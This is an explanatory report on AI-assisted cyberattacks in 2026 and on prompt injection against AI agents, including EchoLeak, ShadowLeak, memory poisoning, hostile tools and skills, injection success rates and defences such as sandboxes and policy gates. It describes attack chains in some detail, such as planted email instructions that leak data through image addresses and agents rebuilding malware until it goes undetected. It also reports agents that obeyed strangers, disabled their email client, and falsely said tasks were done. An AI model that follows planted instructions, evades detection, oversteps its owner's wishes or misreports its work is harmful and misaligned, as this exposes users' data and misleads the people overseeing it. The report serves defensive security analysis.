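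In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by a large international group of experts, judged that autonomous attacks remained limited. That judgement was reasonable at the time and held up for some months. *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends*, by the threat-tracking company Recorded Future, found that in the first half of the year most attackers who used AI were adding it to their existing methods, and few had handed whole operations over to it.

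### The first zero-day exploit linked to AI

The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report by Google Threat Intelligence Group on attackers' use of AI, described the first zero-day exploit that the team believes an attacker developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups had planned together to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web page. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code on a phone) that follows a password.

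The flaw was a logic error. A developer had added an exception that trusted certain requests, which contradicted the rule that everyone must pass the second check. Automated scanners tend to miss such errors because nothing crashes and each line works as written. A language model can compare what the developer seems to have intended with what the code allows.

Google had "high confidence" that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, although it doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini. It based this confidence on the exploit script, which was full of textbook-style explanatory comments and included an official-looking severity score that nobody had issued. This is strong evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

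The exploit caused no known harm. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. The exploit also worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password.

The same report covers two cases with more autonomy. A suspected Chinese group used two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. Hexstrike kept a running record of what it had learned about the target and used it to choose which scanning program to run next. Strix checked whether suspected vulnerabilities were real.

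The other case is PROMPTSPY, malicious software for Android phones that contains a small agent. It lists everything visible on the screen and sends the list to a Gemini model with a goal. The model returns an action, such as a tap at a certain position, and the software performs it. Its makers can change the goal without changing the rest of the program, so they could use it for many tasks on a victim's phone. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it and found no copies in its app store.

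### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers a much larger set of cases, drawn from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them show how attackers divided the work.

| Attackers | What agents did | What people did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Set up phishing sites, ran commands inside victims' networks, rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Directed the intrusions and refined the agents' instructions | Took over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority and emails from at least eight organisations |
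| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Searched for leaked credentials, explored victims' systems, wrote scripts to copy data | Set general goals and demanded ransoms | Took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | Looked for zero-days around the clock and scouted foreign governments' networks | Built the workflows and took a direct part in some intrusions | Took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
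| Russian-speaking criminal | Probed websites and exploited the flaws they found | Listed the targets and pursued payment | Took 26 gigabytes from one victim, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
| French-speaking political activist | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped write a new exploit | Chose political parties, media and think tanks as targets | Took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions |

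The Russian case shows how agents can weaken a common defence. Security products recognise malware partly by its known features, or signatures. Attackers used to spend time rewriting their tools after a security company published a new signature, and that delay was part of the defence. The Russian group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, change the code, rebuild it and test it again until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker could, at least in theory, get around new signatures faster than defenders can issue them.

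The ShinyHunters affiliates used agents more for volume. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left in it by mistake. Another broke into a software provider and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which give access to an account without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of that work. The person in charge often didn't understand the victim's systems and left the details to the agent.

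Several of these attackers also stole access to AI models. Companies that build products on a model use an API key, a kind of password that identifies the account to be charged for each use. An attacker with a stolen key pays nothing, and the records point to the key's owner. When the affiliates found such keys inside a victim's network, they switched their own agents to them, and they used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activist used stolen keys throughout a month-long campaign.

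The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's less restricted models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. The harm in the table therefore came from models that score well below the best on tests such as ExploitGym. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't show what a typical criminal does with AI.

### A theft built in an afternoon

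Google's September report describes an attack from the second quarter of 2026 that needed very little preparation. A criminal who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud servers and built a system of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents scanned for targets and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. They fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. CyberInsider instead describes the six hours as the time taken to build and launch the operation.

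On either reading, the set-up was notably fast. The Russian spies in Anthropic's report had a large custom toolkit, while this attacker used a commercial coding product and some text files. The person still did the planning and wrote or obtained the instructions. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack from start to finish.

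### ARTEX and other ready-made tools

Attackers no longer have to build their own agents. Programmers have written agents that automate penetration tests, in which security companies attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. In July 2026 a Chinese developer published one called ARTEX for anyone to download. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX turns it into commands that a team of agents runs. It has no model of its own and works with many commercial and open ones.

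Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, lists victims in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and other sectors. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, criminals using the tool stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

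The attackers mostly ran ARTEX on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. These were capable enough for the attacks, and the FBI saw no sign that they refused requests presented as penetration testing.

ARTEX's developer denied responsibility for the crimes and took the tool offline in October (Jonathan Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, 2026), but copies and a paid version remained available. One count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers (ThreatRoundup, *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments*, 2026).

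States as well as criminals use ARTEX. ThreatRoundup reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, linked an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a group it calls Vapor Panda. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre has confirmed five attacks that involved AI agents. The FBI said in a further notice on 5 December that the tools automate the work from first scan to data theft, while people still pick the targets and supervise.

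### The automated attacks Google found in November

In the case with the least human involvement, Google found a system called exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. The system, described in the November edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, connects several agents to leading commercial models and to models on local machines.

When the maker of a popular web application publishes a security fix, exploit_agent compares the code before and after the change. An agent works out the flaw from the changed lines and drafts an exploit, which the system then runs against websites that may not have the fix yet.

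The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, small programs that let an attacker send commands to a website's server (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). One script removed web shells that rival attackers had planted. The victims' data suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

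Google announced that attackers had reached Stage 5 on its scale of how much of an attack AI carries out. At Stage 5, AI models carry out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved, according to *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026). This seems to conflict with *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), which reports that AI ran the attack from start to finish with no human in the loop.

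The two descriptions probably refer to different things. Stage 5 is a rating of the threat as a whole, including the many intrusions in which people direct tools like ARTEX. Google's statement about having no human in the loop is narrower than Otto's summary. In the sentence Otto quotes, it applies to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, likewise listed the automated parts as finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and using them to gain access in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026).

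A person was certainly behind exploit_agent. Somebody set up the server and supplied the API keys, and a comment in one file told the user where to enter them. The operation could still break into websites without further input from that person. It is less clear whether a person ran the scripts for the later steps. "Fully automated" fairly describes the path from a published fix to a break-in, but it would be an overstatement to say that AI ran the whole criminal operation.

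Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful than the headlines, telling Information Age that Google had found a system set up to go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in without a person steering each step". The same comment about API keys referred to the system as a "pilot", so its operator may still have been testing it.

The International AI Safety Report's February judgement now needs revising. Attacks that run without human approval were previously only predicted, but one has now been documented. Attacks in which agents do most of the work under human direction have become common enough for the FBI to issue two warnings in a month. The evidence for complete autonomy is still limited because it comes mainly from one server.

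### How reliable these accounts are

Most of this record comes from companies that sell AI, security products or both. When Google announced Stage 5, it also promoted Google AI Threat Defense, a service that finds and fixes flaws. Anthropic's reports advertise how well it catches misuse, though they also publicise criminals' use of its models. These interests don't make the accounts false, but they give companies reasons to choose dramatic cases and describe them as firsts.

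Each company also sees only some of the attacks. Anthropic can study in detail what people do with Claude, but it can't see an attacker who runs DeepSeek on a private server. Google's Mandiant unit investigates break-ins for clients, so it learns little about attacks on small firms, most of which never hire such investigators. Anthropic found that the share of medium- or high-risk attackers among those it studied rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. Part of that increase could come from better detection, and the risk scores are Anthropic's own.

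Official warnings can also contain errors. The FBI's alert originally linked ARTEX to a compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customers' accounts. The version reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. Attempted sign-ins may fail, so the actual harm could be far smaller than the original wording suggested.

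Identifying who was responsible is even harder. The evidence that Russian-speaking hackers were behind exploit_agent is the Russian comments in its files. Those comments may come from the software's developer rather than its user, and an attacker could also plant them to mislead investigators. Google did not name a group or a state. Anthropic adds that an attack's sophistication once helped investigators identify its source, because only states had the resources for certain methods. That clue is becoming less useful now that a lone activist can run a similar campaign.

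The largest gap in the record is attacks that nobody noticed. Investigators found exploit_agent on an exposed server and other cases through accounts that the attackers held with American companies. A careful group running an open model on its own hardware would not be found in either way. Failed attacks are also missing, which makes agents look more dependable than they are. These gaps make it hard to estimate how often agents do these things, though the record is good evidence that they can.

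### What autonomy changes for an attacker

Speed is the best-documented change. ARTEX's users sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, and a ShinyHunters affiliate took about as long to turn one stolen developer token into full control of a victim's cloud systems. Skilled people could sometimes move this fast before, but an agent can do it at any hour and on every attempt because it doesn't stop to read documentation or look up error messages.

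Attackers are also using more zero-days. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from about 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. That count covers all attackers, so AI may explain only some of the rise. Writing exploits quickly can also produce many useless ones. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Defenders still had to spend time finding out which ones worked.

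The number of targets agents can reach may matter more than their speed. If a criminal working by hand can try 10 firms a month and gets into 5% of them, that makes one victim every two months. If agents let the same person try 1,000 firms, and the success rate falls by half, there will be 25 victims a month. A small accounting firm can then become worth attacking, because nobody has to spend a week on it. Information Age reports that in an August campaign, attackers used language models to test known flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, and to draw up lists of targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations.

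Attackers also need less skill than before. The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Costello expects the biggest effect on smaller criminal groups, including ransomware gangs, which used to pay specialists for some of the work. He thinks states keep an advantage in long, carefully planned operations, and Anthropic's cases support this view. The Russian spies took over hotel Wi-Fi management systems to reach particular guests connected with Ukraine. They had to know whom to follow and where those people stayed, and a beginner would find such a plan much harder to devise than an agent would find it to carry out.

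AI agents have also made attacks cheaper, especially for attackers who run them on a stolen API key. The cost of labour used to keep criminals away from targets that were unlikely to pay, but an attacker with agents can afford many failed attempts.

### What has stayed the same

The methods are mostly old. Mancini reports that John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said these attacks don't rely on "groundbreaking methods" but exploit problems that nobody has fixed. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen or leaked credentials. The FBI's list of ways ARTEX's users got into networks includes weak administrator passwords, passwords left in the code of web pages, stolen remote access settings and websites that didn't check who was making a request. Careful administrators could have fixed nearly all of these weaknesses without knowing anything about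 AI.

The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report had agents take apart the software of network devices, suggest possible flaws and test exploits against copies in a laboratory, which produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. If other groups copy the method, prompt updates will protect organisations less well. For now, such work seems rare among the known cases, and attackers have little reason to use a zero-day against a firm whose password they can already buy.

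Ordinary defences can also still stop agents that have got inside. When ARTEX's agents tried to move from one machine to the central servers that control a company's accounts, security software on those machines blocked them. The FBI also saw the agents listing which computers lacked the software, so a few old machines that an organisation forgets to protect could become targets.

The agents also leave many traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group described them as trading "stealth for velocity", according to Markovic, though it expects later versions to be harder to detect. ARTEX sends bursts of requests, creates accounts seconds apart and sometimes leaves its own name in the records. Defenders have little time to act on these signs when an intrusion takes three hours, so the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, advise organisations to decide in advance who may cancel credentials and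 disconnect systems, ThreatRoundup reports.

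## How outsiders take control of an AI agent

Criminals who want an agent inside a company can try to take control of one the company already runs instead of building their own. An outsider who can influence what the accounting firm's office agent reads may be able to use the agent's access without breaking in.

Outsiders usually take control of an AI agent through prompt injection. Researchers call it direct when the attacker types the hostile text to the agent, and indirect when the agent reads the text in an email, a web page or a file. Attacks on other people's agents are mostly indirect, because attackers can seldom type to those agents directly.

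### Why models confuse data with instructions

Everything an agent reads enters the same prompt as its instructions, which the model receives as one long sequence of text. Xu and Chen explain in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) that the model therefore often lacks a reliable way to distinguish commands from data. Ranking the parts of the prompt by source, as Codex does, doesn't solve this, because the labels that mark each source are also text in the sequence. The model has learned to tend to follow those labels, but no software makes it do so.

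Databases have a similar problem with a better solution. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form field meant for a surname, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats a surname as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that ordinary language has no fixed format that would allow such strict checks. The same sentence can also be data or an instruction, depending on the agent's task. If a client's email says "Please send me the March invoice", that sentence is data when the employee wants a summary of the mailbox, but a legitimate request when the employee has told the agent to answer clients.

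Attackers imitate sources that a model tends to obey. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, sorted the attack techniques used in a large public competition. Text that looked like the model's own reasoning was the most successful. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, they worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models, so the weakness is not limited to one company's product.

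### EchoLeak, from planted email to stolen data

In January 2025, Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. According to Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction, exploiting the flaw, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), took one email and no click from the victim.

The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like routine business mail. Microsoft had a classifier to catch text aimed at Copilot, but it missed this email because it read like a request to a human colleague. The email stays in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about something related. Copilot then searches for relevant material, finds the email along with internal documents, and puts them all into one prompt.

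The planted text instructs Copilot to include confidential details from that prompt in its answer, as part of a web address on the attacker's server. The attacker needed this address to get the data out because Copilot had no tool for sending emails. Microsoft's software removed external links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. An ordinary link would still have required a click, so the attacker has Copilot present the address as an image, which the employee's app tries to load automatically. Loading an image involves sending a request to its address, which in this case contains the confidential details.

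The app loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request, so the attacker could route the image through it and read the secret in their own server's logs. In the email, the attacker could also tell Copilot not to mention the message, and the employee would see at most a broken image.

Researchers showed that EchoLeak worked on a real product, but Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

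Only part of this chain depended on the model's error, and the rest relied on ordinary software weaknesses. If the app had not loaded images automatically, the theft would have required a click instead of happening silently.

A related flaw, ShadowLeak, took fewer steps to exploit because the agent could browse the web. Researchers sent a Gmail user an email with invisible instructions. When the user asked ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to go through the mailbox, the agent looked up sensitive data and visited a web address that contained it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the service's own servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

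### Memory poisoning

Both of those attacks end when the task ends, but memory poisoning lasts longer because the agent stores the hostile content and retrieves it for other tasks.

Suppose an attacker emails the office agent to say that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account number in a note. A month later, an employee asks it to prepare the supplier's payment, and it retrieves the note and fills in the attacker's account. By then the email may be gone, and nothing about the payment request looks unusual. A false fact is enough for this attack to work, even if the note contains no instructions.

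Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an attack called MINJA, which plants false records in an agent's memory through queries alone. It planted them 98.2% of the time, though the rate at which they later cause harm may be lower.

Some agents can also edit the files that store their operating instructions. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running a personal agent, adds these files to the prompt at every turn, so an attacker who gets the agent to change one can influence everything it does afterwards.

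Other agents write small programs, called skills, and save them for reuse. *EVOMAL* (2026) examines what happens when a saved skill is malicious. The agent may use it as a template for a new skill and copy the harmful part, which then runs with the agent's privileges. Deleting the original would leave the copies in place.

### Hostile tools and packages

An agent has to read each tool's description to know when to use it. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and anyone can set up a server that offers tools through it. Chu describes how a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description. The agent may then leak data while appearing to use the tool as intended.

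Coding agents constantly read text written by strangers. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists the places in a software project where an attacker can put such text: the introductory document, instruction files that the agent loads automatically, skill files, code comments, and the output of commands. If the office agent installs a package for producing invoices, the package's documentation enters the agent's prompt. The package's code may also run with the agent's privileges, in which case the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model.

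*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that attacks on two coding agents, Qwen Code and Gemini CLI, succeeded in 74.0% of 2,813 runs. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the agent said it would run the planted command. They could confirm almost no executions, mainly because they stopped each run after two minutes and used a restrictive sandbox. The figure is therefore good evidence that the agents accepted the instructions, but little evidence of how much damage would have followed.

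### Spread between agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. A hijacked agent that summarises the accounting firm's mail could pass hostile instructions to the agent that approves payments, which may treat them as a legitimate message from another agent. If the two share a memory, a single poisoned note reaches both. If they share a credential, whoever controls the mail agent can also use the payment agent's access.

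*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spreads by itself among OpenClaw agents and changes their stored instructions. The researchers tested it with four models, then switched on OpenClaw's built-in protections. In a sandbox, an infected agent could still write to its instruction file, but the change disappeared at the end of the session and never reached the host computer. The sandbox worked regardless of how the model responded to the attack.

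### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

Most research on these attacks uses short, scripted tasks. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) encouraged twenty AI researchers to break things while interacting with six continuously running agents for two weeks in February 2026. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran OpenClaw on its own virtual machine and had long-term memory, an email account, access to a group chat and unrestricted use of the command line.

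The researchers describe eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, were deceived by someone posing as the owner, and passed unsafe practices to one another. In a dispute over a confidential email, one agent had no tool for deleting the message, so it disabled its email client without checking that the information was gone. Several agents reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't.

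In some of these attacks, a stranger simply asked the agent to act, or used the owner's name, without hiding any text. The agent had no reliable way to check who was entitled to give it orders. Filters that look for planted instructions would do little to stop these attacks.

The agents also withstood five attempts, including a request to help forge emails and an injection that an attacker broadcast to several of them. Shapira and colleagues chose their cases to show what can go wrong, so the eleven failures and five successes don't give a failure rate. The agents had far more freedom than official guidance recommends, and people initiated most of their actions. Still, a test with one planted email would miss some of the ways the study found to take over an agent.

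### How often injection succeeds

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in late 2025. Each agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled one piece of what it read next. In one scenario, a user asked which emails were urgent, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

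Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those models are now outdated, but later results come from different tests. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the results OpenAI published in August for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's results on a separate benchmark by Gray Swan, which also ran the competition.

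| Model and test | Who or what made the attacks | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | People, including all their trial runs | 0.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | Attacks rated "very strong" | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Anthropic's test | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
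| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | Anthropic's test | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks in chat | OpenAI's automated attacker | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |

The failure rates in this table depend on how each test was run, so they don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is ten times as safe as Opus 4.5. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure is for attacks typed into a chat, and the model failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. The two single-attempt rates for Opus 4.5 differ ninefold because the benchmark used strong attacks, while the competition counted every experiment by every participant. Opus 4.6 never failed when the agent wrote code, but it failed more than one time in six when the agent clicked through a graphical interface.

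The definition of success matters as much. The pass rates given by Dziemian and colleagues imply that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, but in about three-quarters of those cases its final answer failed the check, so the attack didn't count. The choice of denominator can change a rate just as much. The competition's 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging.

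Comparisons within one test are more reliable. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than Sonnet 4.6. So models are improving, but in the competition, more capable models were not reliably safer than less capable ones from other companies.

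Old attacks also become less useful as tests once developers train against them. Gray Swan has therefore repeated the competition with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also started a public bug bounty that pays people for successful injections against the versions of agents that customers use.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

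A failure rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this comes to about 63%. Even at the 0.05% that OpenAI reports for direct attacks, a thousand independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

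If attempts were independent, Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7% would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because success rates differ widely between scenarios. If an attack works 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, the average is 1%, but a hundred attempts succeed at least once in only about 43% of scenarios. More attempts can never raise that figure above 50%. Assuming independence can also underestimate an attacker's success, since one who learns from each failure may do better than one who repeats the same email.

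The accounting firm's own test results matter little to an attacker who doesn't care which victim falls for the attack. If that attacker emails the agents of 10,000 firms, with a 0.5% chance of success at each, they should expect about 50 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Filters and instructions to the model

Filters scan incoming text for planted instructions, or outgoing text for leaks. They are easy to add and stop crude, familiar attacks. Microsoft's classifier would probably have caught an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions. But attackers can rephrase until something gets through, as they did with EchoLeak. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past defences that had been reported to stop every attack. In Anthropic's screen-based test of Opus 4.6, extra safeguards cut attackers'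 success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Strict filters also block useful material. Preventing Copilot from using outside emails restores a boundary, but it also means Copilot can't answer questions about what a client wrote.

Telling the model to be careful is even easier, but much less effective. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and had them judge 150 proposed actions five times each. The models allowed 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. One model treated the request to carry out an action as approval for it. Even with output randomness set to zero, repeated verdicts on the same case agreed only 49 to 71% of the time.

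### Narrow permissions

Restricting an agent's access limits the damage a hijacker can do. If the office agent's credential opens only the test server, a hijacker can't use it to reach the payroll, even if the model follows every instruction in a hostile email.

Many organisations don't limit their agents to the permissions they need. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes two large systems that both let agents run any code and gave them excessive privileges, access to all files and an open internet connection. Writing narrow permissions takes work, and an agent will stop and ask when it lacks a permission it needs.

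Permissions also don't help when the agent is allowed to take the harmful action. *AgentBound* (2025) presents a system that gives each tool server a list of the resources it may use. The system stopped all nine attacks that tried to use system resources outside the list, but it isn't designed to stop a server from abusing the resources on it. The emails in the competition scenario are an example of this problem, since an agent that sorts mail needs permission to mark messages as read.

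Enforcing the rules is harder than writing them. The eight coding agents in *ParseGap* (2026) check the text of a command and then pass it to a shell, the program that runs commands. If the checker and the shell interpret the text differently, the agent may run something that nobody approved. Jing avoids this by having agents submit actions as structured requests, with the operation and the file in separate fields, to a separate program called the policy gate, which applies fixed rules to each request. In an early version, an agent could get approval for one file and swap in another before the action ran, so Jing tied each approval to the file's exact contents and made it valid for only one use.

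In a benchmark of 313 cases, 98.3% of attacks succeeded when the agent's commands ran directly. The gate and file checks reduced that to 30.8%, and adding a sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Jing wrote both the defence and the test, so a determined outsider might succeed more often than the test attacks did.

### Sandboxes

In *Security of AI Agents*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a sandbox blocks attacks carried out through an agent. They built a command-line agent on GPT-3.5 and gave it 95 malicious tasks, such as reading confidential data, altering files or using up the computer's memory. The model wrote attack commands for 90 of them. Without a sandbox, 76 attacks succeeded, or 80% of the tasks. None succeeded inside a suitably configured container, a common kind of sandbox.

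The experiment didn't test resistance to injection, because the malicious requests came from the user. It also used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. The main result doesn't depend heavily on the model, because a container blocks a forbidden command whatever led the model to write it. A newer agent that can find and exploit flaws in the container itself would be a harder test.

More recent work found weaknesses where the sandbox connects to the rest of the system. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), nine serious attacks succeeded through what the host computer shared with the container, for instance when a program outside it handled files that the agent had written. No attack broke out of the container directly. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested a sandbox that confined only the commands an agent ran. In eight attacks, the agent planted files that a developer later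 ran outside the sandbox, and all eight succeeded.

A sandbox also has to let the agent do its job, so the office agent must still be able to reach the mailbox and the client website from inside it. A sandbox for commands would not have stopped EchoLeak, where the harm came from an image in an answer.

### Separating trusted from untrusted data

A more ambitious defence keeps untrusted text out of the agent's decisions about what to do next. In a design called CaMeL, which Jing summarises, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks how each piece of data may be used.

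Suppose an employee asks the office agent to send a client the March invoice, using the address in the client's latest email. The planning model fixes the steps before the quarantined model reads the email: find the email, extract the address, find the invoice and send it. Hidden text in the email can't add a step that forwards the client list, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The software therefore needs a further rule, such as requiring approval when an address comes from an outside email.

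Completing the plan in advance makes the agent less flexible. This works badly for a request like "deal with whatever the clients need today", where each step depends on what the emails say. Someone also has to write the rules about which data may go where.

*Flowsh* (2026) applies a related idea to the command line. It labels files and network data by origin, keeps the labels across sessions, and restricts what commands may do with the data. Compared with a loosely configured sandbox, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office-type task and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. These figures assume that the person reviewing approval requests always makes the right decision.

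### Human approval

Approval can stop an attack that every other defence missed, provided the person approving notices something wrong. An employee may well reject a request to email the client list to an unknown address, but is unlikely to spot a false account number in an otherwise normal payment. After fifty harmless requests, the employee may also approve the next one without reading it. Asking for fewer approvals can therefore improve safety as well as reduce work.

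Checking an agent's work afterwards is no easier. The successful attacks in the competition left a final answer that looked innocent, and Dziemian and colleagues consider the full record of an agent's actions too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. Having a second agent approve actions saves time, but a hijacked agent may be able to persuade it to approve harmful ones. Requiring approval also slows an agent down, so a firm that wants work done overnight will be tempted to drop the requirement.

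### Can system design contain the problem?

Supporters of containment argue that security doesn't require a model that resists every injection. Web browsers run untrusted code and limit what it can reach instead of trying to judge whether it is malicious. The same approach stopped AgentWorm's changes from reaching the host computer, and Microsoft closed EchoLeak without first teaching a model to distinguish instructions from data. Fixed rules outside the model also let a defender say exactly which actions are impossible, which the defender can't learn from a success rate.

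The pessimistic view is that injection follows from how current models work, so it will return in new forms as long as agents act on what they read. The competition results support this view, since attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the other models 44 to 81% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a general weakness in how models follow instructions. Training has lowered attack success rates, but the formula for repeated attempts shows that a low rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying.

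These views are mostly compatible, and the same researchers who see a basic weakness in the models also call for defences in the surrounding system. The disagreement is about how useful an agent remains once it is well contained. For a narrow job with known steps, the evidence favours containment. A general assistant that reads strangers' messages, has access to private data and can send information out will remain exposed, because those three abilities are all an attacker needs and its ordinary work requires them.

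Existing research doesn't establish how well containment holds up over time. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that no type of defence was strong in all of robustness, coverage, cost and scalability. Most defences target injection, and few address hostile instructions that spread between agents. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, such as the false bank details that stay unused in memory for a month.

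The accounting firm could still make itself a much less attractive target by splitting its agent in two. One agent would read the mailbox, including the white text in a stranger's message, but would have no credential to forward and no way to send anything out. The other would edit the website and never see an email. But when a client writes that the invoices won't download, an employee would have to read the message and describe the problem to the website agent.

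## How AI agents have attacked systems without being told to

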